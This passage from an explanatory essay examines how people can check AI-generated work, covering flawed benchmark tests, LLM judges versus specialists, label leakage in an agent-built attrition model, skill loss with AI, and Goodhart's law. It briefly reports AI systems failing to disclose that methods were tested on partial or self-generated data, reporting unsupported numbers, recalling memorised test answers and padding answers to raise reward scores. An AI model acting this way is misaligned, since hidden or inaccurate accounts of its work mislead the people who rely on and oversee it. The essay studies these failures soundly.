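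Some of these tests required details that the task never mentioned. If the task is to add a function that totals an order, and the test requires the name "order_total", a correct function called "total_order" will fail. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original solutions from memory, so a model might pass a test by recalling the answer. This would inflate its score, much as label leakage inflates a predictive model's accuracy score by giving the model the information behind its answers.

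Given the errors that METR and OpenAI found, someone judging a single program couldn't be sure that a pass meant it worked or that a failure meant it didn't, even if the overall pass rate were about right.

Ordinary tests may also leave out security. The oven firm's order form might let staff look up a customer by name. A test enters "Kim" and checks that Kim's orders appear. An attacker could enter text that the database treats as a command, and get every customer's orders. A form with this weakness still passes the test because it works for ordinary names. Mark Vero and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, had language models write the server side of web applications, then attacked the programs that worked and could break into about half of them. People who use AI may not notice the danger. Neil Perry and colleagues (2023) found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than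 people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

If the manager asks the AI to write more tests, she then has to judge the tests. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, had three small language models write tests for known bugs without showing them how developers had fixed the bugs. A useful test fails while the bug is present and passes once it is fixed. Of 1,255 attempts, 722 produced a test that ran and failed on the faulty code. Without the fix, a user could have seen only that failure, not whether the test would pass on the corrected code.

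Only 28.8% of those 722 tests met the full standard, which required a test to pass after the real fix, pass again on a repeat run, and still fail after an unrelated change. Most of the tests that failed on the faulty code did so for a reason that had nothing to do with the fix, which could be a mistake in the test itself. Larger models would surely write better tests, but a user who checked only whether a test failed still couldn't tell a good one from a bad one.

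### Do LLM judges agree with specialists?

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, or 68% and 64% when the researchers told it to act as an expert. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

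GPT-4 often preferred the more detailed answer, but specialists sometimes wanted a short one that wouldn't confuse or alarm a patient. It also missed advice that the specialists considered harmful.

Lay people agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields. A non-specialist who asks such a judge for a second opinion will therefore often get her own opinion back, and may take it for confirmation. The researchers suggest this is because developers train the models mostly on lay people's preferences. GPT-4 is now old and the study used only 25 questions per field, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. But a judge trained on lay people's ratings today could still have the same problem.

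An LLM judge may do better if specialists tell it what to look for. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested a method owned by their employer, Forum AI. They interviewed senior specialists about how they judge AI answers, turned the interviews into written standards and had other experts apply those standards to examples. They then adjusted an LLM judge to match the experts' labels as closely as they could.

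Goldfarb and colleagues' main test concerned the sources that AI models cite when they answer questions about the news. The judge sorted 146 sources into six categories, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial, and matched the experts on 79% of them. The researchers also had two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, devise their own standards. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.79 at spotting bad sources with the experts' standards, 0.30 with Codex's and 0.03 with Claude Code's.

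This comparison favours the experts' judge. The experts counted commercial and informal sources as bad by definition, and only their judge was given that definition. The result shows that a capable model may not apply specialists' criteria without being given them, but a fairer comparison would have used a rival judge with the same definition and without the months of interviews. It matters most to a reader which answers are well sourced overall. On that question, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts', compared with 0.14 and 0.16 for the other two judges. Goldfarb and colleagues have not yet reported whether their judge can determine if an answer's factual claims are true.

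A judge that is right most of the time can still rank two versions of a system in the wrong order. In an example from Schultzberg, 63% of a support chatbot's replies are good before an update and 65% after it. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad replies in both versions. It passes 90% of the good replies from the old version but only 87% from the new one, perhaps because the new version phrases things in an unfamiliar way. Overall, it passes 58.55% of the old replies (90% of 63, plus 5% of 37) and 58.3% of the new ones. The score falls by a quarter of a point even though the chatbot has improved by two points, and scoring more replies would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

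A judge can also look more useful than it is if its verdict partly reflects something the user already knows. Yan and colleagues had five judges rate how well each AI had gone about writing its test. When the researchers gave the largest judge the result of the visible test run, it became noticeably better at picking out good tests, but the user can see that result without a judge. When it wasn't given the result, the largest judge added a little to what the user could predict from the result and the cost of the work. The other four added nothing the researchers could distinguish from zero.

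### Research that runs but doesn't hold up

In open-ended research, a project can work technically and still be poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering competently but made little scientific progress, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A check that the code ran and the experiments finished would presumably have passed both. Two papers is a very small sample, and the original authors already had their own answers to the same questions, so they were well informed but perhaps not neutral.

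Even a check on the results themselves can fail if it tests for the wrong thing. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that AI agents had written for a benchmark of 15 open research problems. It traced 211 reported results back to the agents' files and found that 53 had no support from the experiment they were supposed to describe. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace, so 53 out of 211 isn't an error rate for such papers.

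Of the 53, only 6 were missing from the files, while the other 47 were there but had been taken from the wrong place. One paper credited a new method with a result that belonged to the method it was meant to beat. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a step's running time of 1.57 seconds.

An automatic check that only looks for each number somewhere in the files will therefore miss most of these errors. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The oven manager could make the same mistake by hand. If a chatbot tells her that deliveries take 11.6 days on average, she might find 11.6 in her spreadsheet and feel reassured, even though that figure is for Busan alone.

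Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that matches a number to a result and also compares the words around the number with the result's labels. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly sourced. But it could certify only about a quarter of all the results, and most of the rest were fine too, so failing this check is weak evidence that a result is wrong.

The researchers gave the same evidence to an LLM judge, Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted nearly all the correctly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted 7. Combining the two worked best. In a subset that the researchers had not used to tune any method, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were correctly sourced. The program and the judge probably make different mistakes, since the program relies on exact labels and the judge relies on its reading of the sentence.

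Two judges can also give quite different verdicts on a whole paper. The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed 6 of a sample of 30 papers for research integrity. Claude Opus 5.5, using the same rubric but different software, passed 12. Each was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again, so running either judge twice would not have revealed the disagreement between them.

### How much evidence would justify skipping the expert?

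Schultzberg works out how far a company could rely on a fairly good score. In his example, differences in the judge's score explain 60% of the variation in how much changes to the support chatbot help customers, and the company accepts a 10% risk that a change it adopts doesn't help. It can then adopt a change without an A/B test if the score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points, and drop a change if the score falls by at least 3.02. About 14% of changes can be adopted this way and 6% dropped, so the other 80% still need a test. These figures assume that the company knows exactly how the score relates to the outcome, but in practice it would have to estimate this from past changes.

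A score may become a less reliable guide to the quality of a chatbot's replies as the chatbot changes, or as staff learn to raise the score without improving the replies. A company that trusts the score and stops testing high-scoring changes won't find out. Schultzberg's remedy is to test a random selection of those changes anyway.

The oven manager could do something similar by paying the translator $80 each to check a random selection of the pages that her software scores above 90. A serious mistake costs $2,000, so skipping the translator saves money only if fewer than 4% of such pages contain one. Ten sound pages in a row would be weak evidence of that, because she would see such a run about two times in three even if 4% of the pages were bad. To bring that chance below 5%, she would need 74 sound pages in a row, which would cost $5,920 to check. She is unlikely to send that many warranties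 to Korea, but the software's maker could pay for the checks once and publish the result for all its customers.

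## Can work be finished, score well and still not be understood?

If the software's maker did publish such a check, the oven manager could have good reason to trust her Korean warranties without being able to read them. That might be enough for a warranty. Her sales forecast is different, because the bank will ask how she arrived at it, and she will have to revise it if her biggest customer cuts his order.

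**Understanding** a piece of work means being able to explain the steps that produced it, predict where it will fail, repair it and answer for it. The manager can explain the forecast if she knows that it starts from last year's sales and assumes that her biggest customer renews. She can predict a failure if she knows that the forecast will be too high without that renewal. She can repair it if she can remove the customer's 200 ovens without making the rest of the forecast wrong. To answer for it, she has to give the bank her own reasons and accept the consequences if those reasons were bad.

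She could learn to do all this without being able to build a forecast herself. Understanding a forecast is also different from evaluating it. She might rightly judge a forecast good because its maker has a long record of success, yet be unable to explain it. She might also fully understand a bad forecast.

A finished document is weak evidence that its owner understands the work, and it may leave out what they would need to know. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes an AI research system that sometimes tested its methods on only part of the data, or on data it had generated itself, and did not disclose this in the finished papers. Someone who relied on such a paper would explain the work wrongly.

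### A model that predicts its own definition

Suppose a firm wants to predict which of its employees will leave. It has data on their working hours and meeting time, but not on who left in the past. A predictive model learns from examples with known answers, called labels, so an AI agent that builds one anyway has to invent the labels. It might label people "likely to leave" if they work more than 50 hours a week and spend more than 20 of them in meetings. It then trains a model to predict that label from the same data on hours and meetings. The model's accuracy is close to 100% because it only has to reproduce the agent's rule.

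This is **label leakage**, a flaw in which a predictive model is given the information its maker used to construct the answers, so its accuracy score means little. Suppose the rule labels 150 of 1,000 people as likely to leave, and the model matches those labels perfectly. Over the next year 100 people leave, and long hours turn out to make no difference, so 15 of the 150 go and 85 of the other 850. The model's predictions are correct for only 780 people, the 15 leavers it flagged and the 765 others who stayed. Predicting that nobody would leave would have been correct for 900.

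A careful user might ask whether the agent tested the model on employees who weren't in its training data. The agent could truthfully say yes, but the same rule produced those employees' labels too. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for finding such flaws, demonstrates the problem by adding a column derived from the labels to a dataset. The model's score rose even though the training and test data were properly separated.

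Removing suspicious columns may not help either. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) describes a water-quality dataset whose labels came from a threshold rule over eight of its columns. A model with all 28 columns scored 0.9961 out of 1. Twenty were altered copies of four of the eight, and removing them lowered the score only to 0.9870, because the eight columns that determined the labels were still there. An agent could make the same mistake with the staff data if it combined hours and meetings into a "burnout score", defined the label from that score, and then deleted the score but kept the hours and meetings.

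A near-perfect score might at least make someone suspicious. But if the agent reverses 10% of the labels at random to make the data more realistic, a model that has found the exact rule will score only about 90%. That score looks respectable, but it is no better evidence of who will leave than the near-perfect one.

A prototype of this kind can still be useful if it shows managers what a real model would look like. Its maker has to tell them that the accuracy figure doesn't measure how well it predicts actual departures, because the label is a surrogate that nobody has compared with the outcome. The maker also has to say that managers need records of who left before they rely on the prototype.

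### Twenty professionals and a hiring test

Ma and colleagues gave their 20 participants almost exactly this problem. It came from a large American company's hiring test for data scientists. Candidates had several days to complete the test without AI, while the participants had 30 minutes and an AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had to produce a notebook with a recommended model, working code, example results and a discussion of what it would take to use the model in practice. The instructions said that the data did not show who had left and that dealing with this gap was part of the task.

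The researchers had already found that an agent given only the instructions would produce a model with label leakage and an accuracy of about 90% or more. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with label leakage, and none of them noticed. Four of these 11 counted as experts, based on how they rated their own experience and confidence in data science.

Only two participants, both data scientists, showed that they had recognised leakage or deliberately avoided it. Two novices also submitted models without leakage, but no novice showed any awareness of it when questioned. These two seem to have avoided it unknowingly, so even sound work is weak evidence that its maker understands it.

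Ma and colleagues measured understanding by asking participants five questions: which model they had built, how they had defined the label, what information the model used, whether the data showed who had left, and whether their model had leakage. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Four of seven experts could explain what information their model used, compared with one of ten novices. Five of the 12 novices and three of the eight experts could not say whether the data showed who had left, although the instructions had told them.

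Expertise did not guarantee understanding. Three experts scored zero, while others had the highest scores in the study. One expert who understood little had passed the whole job to three subagents, helpers that the main agent directs. He chose not to look at their intermediate work and ran out of time to review the result. No novice scored above 60%, so a high score seems to have required expertise, though being an expert did not make one likely.

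Novices' notebooks were on average 14.6 percentage points more complete than experts'. Half of the novices submitted a fully working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. Experts' notebooks scored slightly higher for validity, 59% against 50%. Validity included matters such as leakage and whether the limits of an invented label were stated. With so few people, that difference in validity could easily be due to chance.

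### Why the finished notebooks were the least understood

The seven participants who scored in the upper half of the range for understanding had completed 30% of their notebooks on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whom the researchers could score. Two designers submitted complete notebooks but got none of the questions right. One of them had sent the agent only two messages, the first giving the instructions and asking for a plan, and the second asking whether the result met all the requirements. A data scientist answered every question correctly but had finished only an eighth of the notebook.

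The time limit is part of the explanation. Participants who explored the data and questioned the agent's choices had less time left to produce results, and they had only 30 minutes for a task that job applicants had days to do. With a week, the same people might have finished the work and understood it. Participants who built less may also have had less to explain, because the researchers did not count questions about steps a participant never reached.

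The researchers also rated how much of the work each participant left to the agent. People who kept more control understood more (a correlation of 0.73) but finished less (−0.59). Novices tended to overestimate their involvement beforehand, by about one level on a five-level scale, and none underestimated it. However, they were describing their usual work, and may have delegated more than usual because the task was unfamiliar.

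Participants who trusted the agent more were more confident in their output (correlation of 0.68), though their notebooks were no better. Some of that confidence may have come from skill, since people with more expertise also tended to trust the agent more.

Two novices asked the AI to check its own work, and both submitted complete notebooks with leakage. One was the designer who had asked whether the notebook met the requirements, which it did in that it contained everything on the list. The other had several agents criticise one another. A designer who read everything, but admitted that she "cannot really pick out issues", still ended with a validity score of 38%.

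### What people missed without the agent

The participants might have missed these problems because they were busy producing a notebook. For the next 30 minutes, they only had to review a plan and a notebook, without using AI. Both were about how employees used Copilot and whether its use was related to the time they spent on meetings, email and other collaboration.

Ma and colleagues had planted eight flaws in the notebook, five of which also appeared in the plan. The table shows how many of the 20 participants noticed each one.

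| Planted flaw | Noticed in the notebook | Noticed in the plan or the notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out employees who don't use Copilot | 5 | 14 |
| Measures use of Copilot in only one way | 8 | 12 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 9 | 12 |
| Draws conclusions from any correlation above 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Presents the correlations to managers as a bar chart | 4 | 8 |
| Scales the chart so that tiny correlations look large | 3 | not in the plan |
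| Claims a data-cleaning step that the code doesn't perform | 0 | not in the plan |
| Never says that it found no relationship | 0 | not in the plan |

The last flaw is the most serious for anyone using the analysis. The notebook reported correlations of about −0.005 between Copilot use and time spent on collaboration. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a linear relationship with the other. Here that share is 0.0025%, so the analysis found practically no linear relationship. But the notebook's interpretation covered only high and negative correlations, so a reader could conclude from the minus sign that people who use Copilot spend less time in meetings.

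None of the 20 participants pointed out the mistake, although five were data scientists who would surely know what a correlation near zero means. To catch it, they had to compare the number with its interpretation.

Ma and colleagues contrast the first five flaws, which a reader can find in the text, with the last three, which require checking a claim against its evidence. The difference in how often people noticed them is smaller than it looks in the right-hand column, because participants had two chances to notice each of the first five. In the notebook alone, two to nine people noticed each of the first five, compared with three, none and none for the last three. The pattern still resembles Virk and Liu's finding that people notice mistakes on the page more readily than omissions.

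All the participants worked for one large technology company, and most people who use AI at work probably know less about software than the participants. The study had only eight experts, so one person could change their average by several points. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, funded the study, but it has little to gain from a finding that people missed the agent's mistakes. The details of the leakage are more convincing than the averages, because anyone who inspects the 11 notebooks can see the flaw.

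### Do people learn from work they do with AI?

People who finish enough AI-assisted analyses might come to understand them through practice, but the evidence so far suggests this depends on what they do while the AI works.

*GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this question by the consulting firm BCG, in which 480 of its consultants each attempted two of three data-science tasks. Half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4. On a task that involved writing code to clean and combine two sets of sales data, consultants with AI scored 86% as well as a comparison group of BCG data scientists who worked without it, while consultants without AI scored 37%. Even those who had never written code reached 84% with AI, against 29% without.

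The consultants then took a test on all three subjects, which BCG says they had to do without AI. People who had done the coding task scored no better than people who hadn't. One participant said, "I've become a coder now and I don't know how to code". *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an academic paper on the experiment by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, compares the AI to a mechanical suit that strengthens its wearer, and the consultants lost their new abilities without it.

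The participants were unlikely to learn much, because they had at most 90 minutes per task and didn't know that a test was coming. The experiment shows that people can produce good code without learning to code, but not that they would learn nothing over a year.

In a more recent trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured learning directly. The researchers recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks with Trio. The researchers randomly gave half of them a chatbot that could write the complete answer on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

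The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (Shen and Tamkin call it 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%.) If AI had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 100. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

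The largest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skills a person needs to predict where a program will fail and to repair it. A likely reason is that people without AI got more practice. They typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out the causes themselves, while people with AI typically ran into one.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

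| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
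| Had it write the code, then asked about what it had written | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three rows did about as well as those who had no AI. The groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked more questions. But people who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it in, which suggests that thinking about the code mattered more than the time spent on it.

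Asking questions may help less when the subject is completely new. In Ma and colleagues' study, a designer spent the whole session asking the agent about concepts and could not recall the details afterwards. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study already knew Python and other ways to do similar things, so they had more to connect the answers to. If the oven manager asked a chatbot about regression models, she would be more like the designer than the programmers.

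Shen and Tamkin tested people within minutes of an hour-long exercise, so the study can't show what happens over a career. They expect learning to fall further with agents that do more of the work, but they did not test any. Participants with AI seem to have been partly aware of the problem. They reported learning less than the others, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

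Other evidence is more encouraging but less direct. In a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, reported in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 36.9% described using AI for work previously beyond their reach. Some said they had learned new skills from it. The survey can't show how much of that work they could now explain or repair without AI.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that nobody has yet shown that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Trials measure learning in small groups, while AI companies' usage records cover far more people but don't show what they learned. The paper suggests that the effect depends on how people and AI divide the thinking, which fits Shen and Tamkin's results.

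### Do people need to understand what they use?

Many people use things they don't understand, such as anti-lock brakes or the code in their accounting software. An article in Fortune (2024) applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that businesses should increasingly judge the "augmented" worker, the person and the AI together, rather than the person alone. If a consultant with AI cleans data nearly as well as a data scientist, her employer may not care whether she could do it without AI.

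Shen and Tamkin point out that accounting software freed professionals from calculation but left them liable for errors. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that users must understand how language models work. But an accountant who doesn't understand her software's code still understands the accounts. If the tax bill looks too high, she can trace it to a sale that someone entered twice. The designers with complete notebooks, by contrast, could not explain the analysis they had submitted.

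Sometimes people don't need to understand the product either. Suppose the manager asks a chatbot for a program that renames 500 photographs of ovens by model number. She can copy the originals, run the program and look at the new names. If some are wrong, she can ask for another program. She knows what a correct result looks like, will see most failures at once, and loses almost nothing from them.

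Sack and colleagues think that knowing what a correct result looks like also helped their consultants. Most had cleaned data before with software that required no programming, so they could recognise a clean table even if they couldn't read the code that produced it. They had less to judge their work by when building a model to predict football results for an investment strategy. ChatGPT tended to get the goal wrong if they pasted in the whole task, and people with AI were more likely to go wrong than people without it.

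Drivers can also rely on other people's understanding. Engineers understand the brakes, and the manufacturer has tested the same design on many cars and is responsible if the brakes fail. People may eventually come to trust a widely used translation program in a similar way. But if an agent wrote a staffing model for one firm this morning, perhaps no engineer understands it and no other customer has tried it. In that case, only the person who asked for the model can take responsibility for it.

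She could still ask the agent to repair the model when it fails, if she can tell that it has failed. Suppose the firm with 1,000 employees pays a $2,000 bonus to each of the 150 people its model flagged, to encourage them to stay. Even if the bonus makes no difference, 135 of them will still be there a year later. The firm will have spent $300,000, and its managers may well conclude that the model worked.

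## What happens when people aim at a measure they do not fully grasp?

The managers who paid those bonuses misread a number that nobody had tried to inflate. If they now reward the personnel department for the share of flagged employees who stay, the department will have a reason to inflate it. It could push the share above 90% without persuading anyone to stay, for example by flagging people who have just bought a house nearby. The firm would then learn even less from the figure about who is likely to leave.

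### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about the difficulties of British monetary policy. Economists had found a fairly stable relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people held. The Bank hoped to use it to control the money supply, but the relationship then broke down. Goodhart remarked that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", and this remark became known as **Goodhart's law**. The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from a 1997 article about British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It is a little too strong, since a measure can lose only some of its value.

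The American psychologist Donald Campbell had a similar idea at about the same time. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart found it independently. **Campbell's law** holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort whatever it is supposed to monitor. Campbell's example was school tests. Under ordinary teaching, a maths test gives a fair idea of how much maths pupils know. If the score becomes the purpose of the teaching, teachers may drill pupils on likely questions. The score then reveals less about the pupils' maths, which is the problem Goodhart described. Campbell added that the teaching itself is damaged, so pupils may also learn less maths.

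### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that often occur together. An example shows how they differ. The oven manager wants to know which of her support staff are good at helping customers, so she counts the customer emails each of them answers per day.

In **regressional Goodhart**, selecting for a high score selects for luck as well as quality. The employee who answers the most emails in a week is probably better than average, but probably also had a run of easy questions, and is likely to answer fewer next week. Manheim and Garrabrant think this happens with every inexact measure.

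In **extremal Goodhart**, a relationship that holds in the usual range fails outside it. Among employees who answer 20 to 40 emails a day, the faster ones may well give better answers because they know the ovens, but someone who answers 300 a day can't be reading the emails.

In **causal Goodhart**, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Experienced staff answer more emails because they don't have to look things up. If the manager gives everyone a chatbot that drafts replies, the email counts will rise although nobody knows more about ovens. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from the training of language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but a model can learn to raise its score by writing longer answers that contain no more information.

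In **adversarial Goodhart**, people with aims of their own exploit the measure. If the manager pays a dollar per email, an employee can split each answer into three emails. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a "cobra effect", after a story from colonial India, where the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill.

Having honest staff would spare the manager only the problem of split emails. The other problems arose when one employee had an easy week and when she handed out the chatbot, though her staff did nothing wrong in either case.

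### How much is a score of 3 worth?

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's model of regressional Goodhart, a report's score is its quality plus an error. Suppose that quality and error are independent and follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve), with a mean of 0.

If a report scores 3, its quality might be 3 with no error, or 0 with an error of 3, or 4 with an error of −1. Since quality and error vary equally, the best estimate credits half of the score to each, and the expected quality is 1.5. In general, the expected quality is

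S × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)),

where S is the score, Q the quality and E the error. A reader who knows the two variances can make this correction every time, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat. A higher score also still means a better report on average.

Now suppose AI polish adds 2 points to every score without changing the quality. A report that scores 3 would have scored 1 without the polish, so its expected quality is 0.5. This needn't do harm if everyone uses the same polish and the reader knows it, because she can subtract 2 and the ranking stays the same.

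The ranking goes wrong when only some people polish their reports. A polished report that scores 3 has an expected quality of 0.5, while an unpolished one that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, so a reader who picks the report with the higher score gets the one with lower expected quality. If half of all reports are polished, the reader can't tell which ones, and both variances are 1, then about 88% of the reports that score 3 are polished and the expected quality of all reports with that score is about 0.62. Tailored job applications lost much of their value to employers in a similar way.

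Assuming that errors are normally distributed can make the problem look milder than it is. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a higher score is still a good sign. When very large errors are much more common, choosing ever higher scores may become useless for the real goal, or even harmful. Suppose the manager's translation software deducts points for each mistake it finds, so a blank page scores 100. She will never notice this flaw with ordinary translations. But if an AI agent tries thousands of versions and keeps the one with the highest score, she may get the blank page.

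### Paying for what can be counted

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do damage. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991 with a model of a worker whose employer can measure only some of her tasks.

Suppose an employee spends eight hours a day drafting and checking reports, and finds both equally tiring. On a fixed salary she has no reason to prefer either, so she divides her time as her employer asks, say six hours of drafting and two of checking. If the firm starts to pay her an extra $5 per report, only drafting earns her more money, so she stops checking. In this version of the model, any bonus per report has that effect, however small. A real employee may take pride in her work, and would probably check less rather than not at all.

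Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who needs two tasks done but can measure only one may do best to pay a fixed salary. They offered this as a reason so many jobs have little or no performance pay. Another solution is to give the tasks to different people, so that the person who checks the work doesn't lose a bonus by doing so.

AI can make this problem worse. If the employee used to draft one report an hour, an hour of checking cost her a $5 bonus. If she can draft four an hour with a chatbot, the same hour costs her $20 in bonuses. Yet AI-written reports may need more checking than her own did.

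Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) also raises the concern that customer surveys may lead staff to put visible friendliness ahead of technical quality that customers find harder to judge. A dentist whose pay depended on such ratings might spend more time chatting and less on the filling.

### Cheating and sincere mistakes

Holmström and Milgrom's employee knows that checking matters but stops doing it because she isn't paid for it. Other people do the same damage because they have come to treat the measure as the quality it was meant to represent, which is called **surrogation**.

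Two employees might each need a score above 90 on their Korean warranty translations and find that deleting a complicated clause about spare parts raises the score. One deletes it knowing that the buyer needs it, while the other believes that a higher score means a better translation. Both send the same bad translation, but the threat of punishment would deter only the one who knowingly cheated, because the other thinks she is doing what the firm wants.

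In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, participants in a laboratory experiment made words from jumbled letters and reported their own results. Some earned a bonus for reaching a target, some earned a fixed amount per word, and some competed for a prize. They produced about as many correct words under all three systems, but those with a target claimed more words they hadn't made, and they almost certainly knew the claims were false. That may be because a person who is one word short can earn the whole bonus with one false word.

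Surrogation is harder to identify outside a laboratory. *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (Harris and Tayler, 2019) uses the American bank Wells Fargo as its main example. The bank wanted long-term relationships with its customers, and tracked them by counting how many products each customer had. Its chief executive's slogan was "Eight is great". Employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent, and the bank paid heavily in fines and lost business.

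Harris and Tayler argue that the bank had replaced its strategy with its metric. That could well be true of senior managers, who saw the totals and could still believe that more accounts meant closer relationships. But a clerk who secretly opens an account in a customer's name surely knows that the relationship is no closer. Employees under investigation cited pressure more often than incentives as the reason for misconduct, and neither reason involves misunderstanding the goal.

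### The surrogation experiments

The term "surrogation" comes from *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012), which tested how a firm's pay system affects managerial decisions. In its two experiments, people whose pay depended on one measure of the firm's strategy were more inclined to act as if the measure were the strategy than people whose pay depended on several. Having several measures probably makes it harder to forget that none of them is the whole goal.

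Money does not fully explain the tendency, which persisted when Choi and colleagues removed the incentive and when they changed the pay so that people earned less by maximising the measure. This is the best evidence that some of the error was sincere, because people who only wanted the money would have stopped.

In a second paper, from 2013, the same researchers studied how involvement in setting a strategy affects surrogation. People who chose the strategy themselves surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no such effect, which surprised the researchers.

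Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 people online to stand in for managers and randomly gave them either fixed pay or pay for performance. Akinyele reports that performance pay made surrogation significantly worse. The imaginary firm's culture, strict or flexible, made no detectable difference, though with 80 people in four groups the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Paul Black and colleagues (2021) found that people may start to surrogate as soon as they know the firm measures something, even if no pay depends on it.

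Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found that people whose pay was tied to a measure distorted their decisions to raise it, and that this partly explained why they came to think the measure mattered more for the real outcome. He suggests that they may have been reducing the discomfort of acting against their own beliefs. When he let people explain their decisions in writing, they distorted them less and were also less prone to surrogation, which means treating the measure as if it were the outcome itself.

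Surrogation does little harm if the measure is good enough. In Harris and Tayler's example, a ball-bearing factory requires a diameter of 10 mm, give or take 0.0001 mm. A production manager who thinks that this is all "quality" means will still make good bearings. In a field study of 27 managers, Jeff Reinking and colleagues found that some executives design dashboards so that their staff will treat the figures as the strategy. This can work if the executives know what they want and have chosen the figures well. The oven manager can't be sure that her translation score is a good choice.

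### Does poor understanding make the distortion worse?

There is good reason to expect that it does. Choi and colleagues explain surrogation with a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in which people unknowingly replace a hard question with an easier one. This happens when the real target is hard to assess, a substitute comes readily to mind, and the person doesn't consciously reject the substitute. For the oven manager, the real target is good legal Korean and the substitute is the 94 on her screen. A Korean lawyer who saw a bad page with that score would stop trusting the software, but the manager would have no reason to.

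The experiments varied how people were paid, how many measures they had and whether they helped choose the strategy. They show that incentives make surrogation worse and that it can occur without incentives. None of them compared people who could judge the target quality with people who couldn't, so it is a reasonable but untested guess that non-specialists are more prone to surrogation.

Harris and Tayler rely on a suggestive case from practice. Intermountain Healthcare, an American hospital group, wanted its doctors to avoid unnecessary treatment of lower back pain, most of which goes away within weeks. It measured how often they waited at least four weeks before ordering a scan or anything more invasive. A doctor who surrogated, treating the measure as the goal, would make every patient wait, including those who needed treatment at once. Intermountain involved its doctors in designing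 the strategy, paid no bonus for waiting and set the target at 80% to remind them that some patients should not wait. One of its directors says that doctors who help to design an objective understand it better and often make the right decision in spite of a metric.

But Tayler had advised Intermountain, and the article does not compare it with a similar hospital group. The doctors also understood back pain before anyone asked them to design a strategy. If anything, the 2013 experiment is evidence against the idea that a better grasp of the strategy protected people, since deliberating about it did not help. Perhaps people who choose a strategy feel more committed to it.

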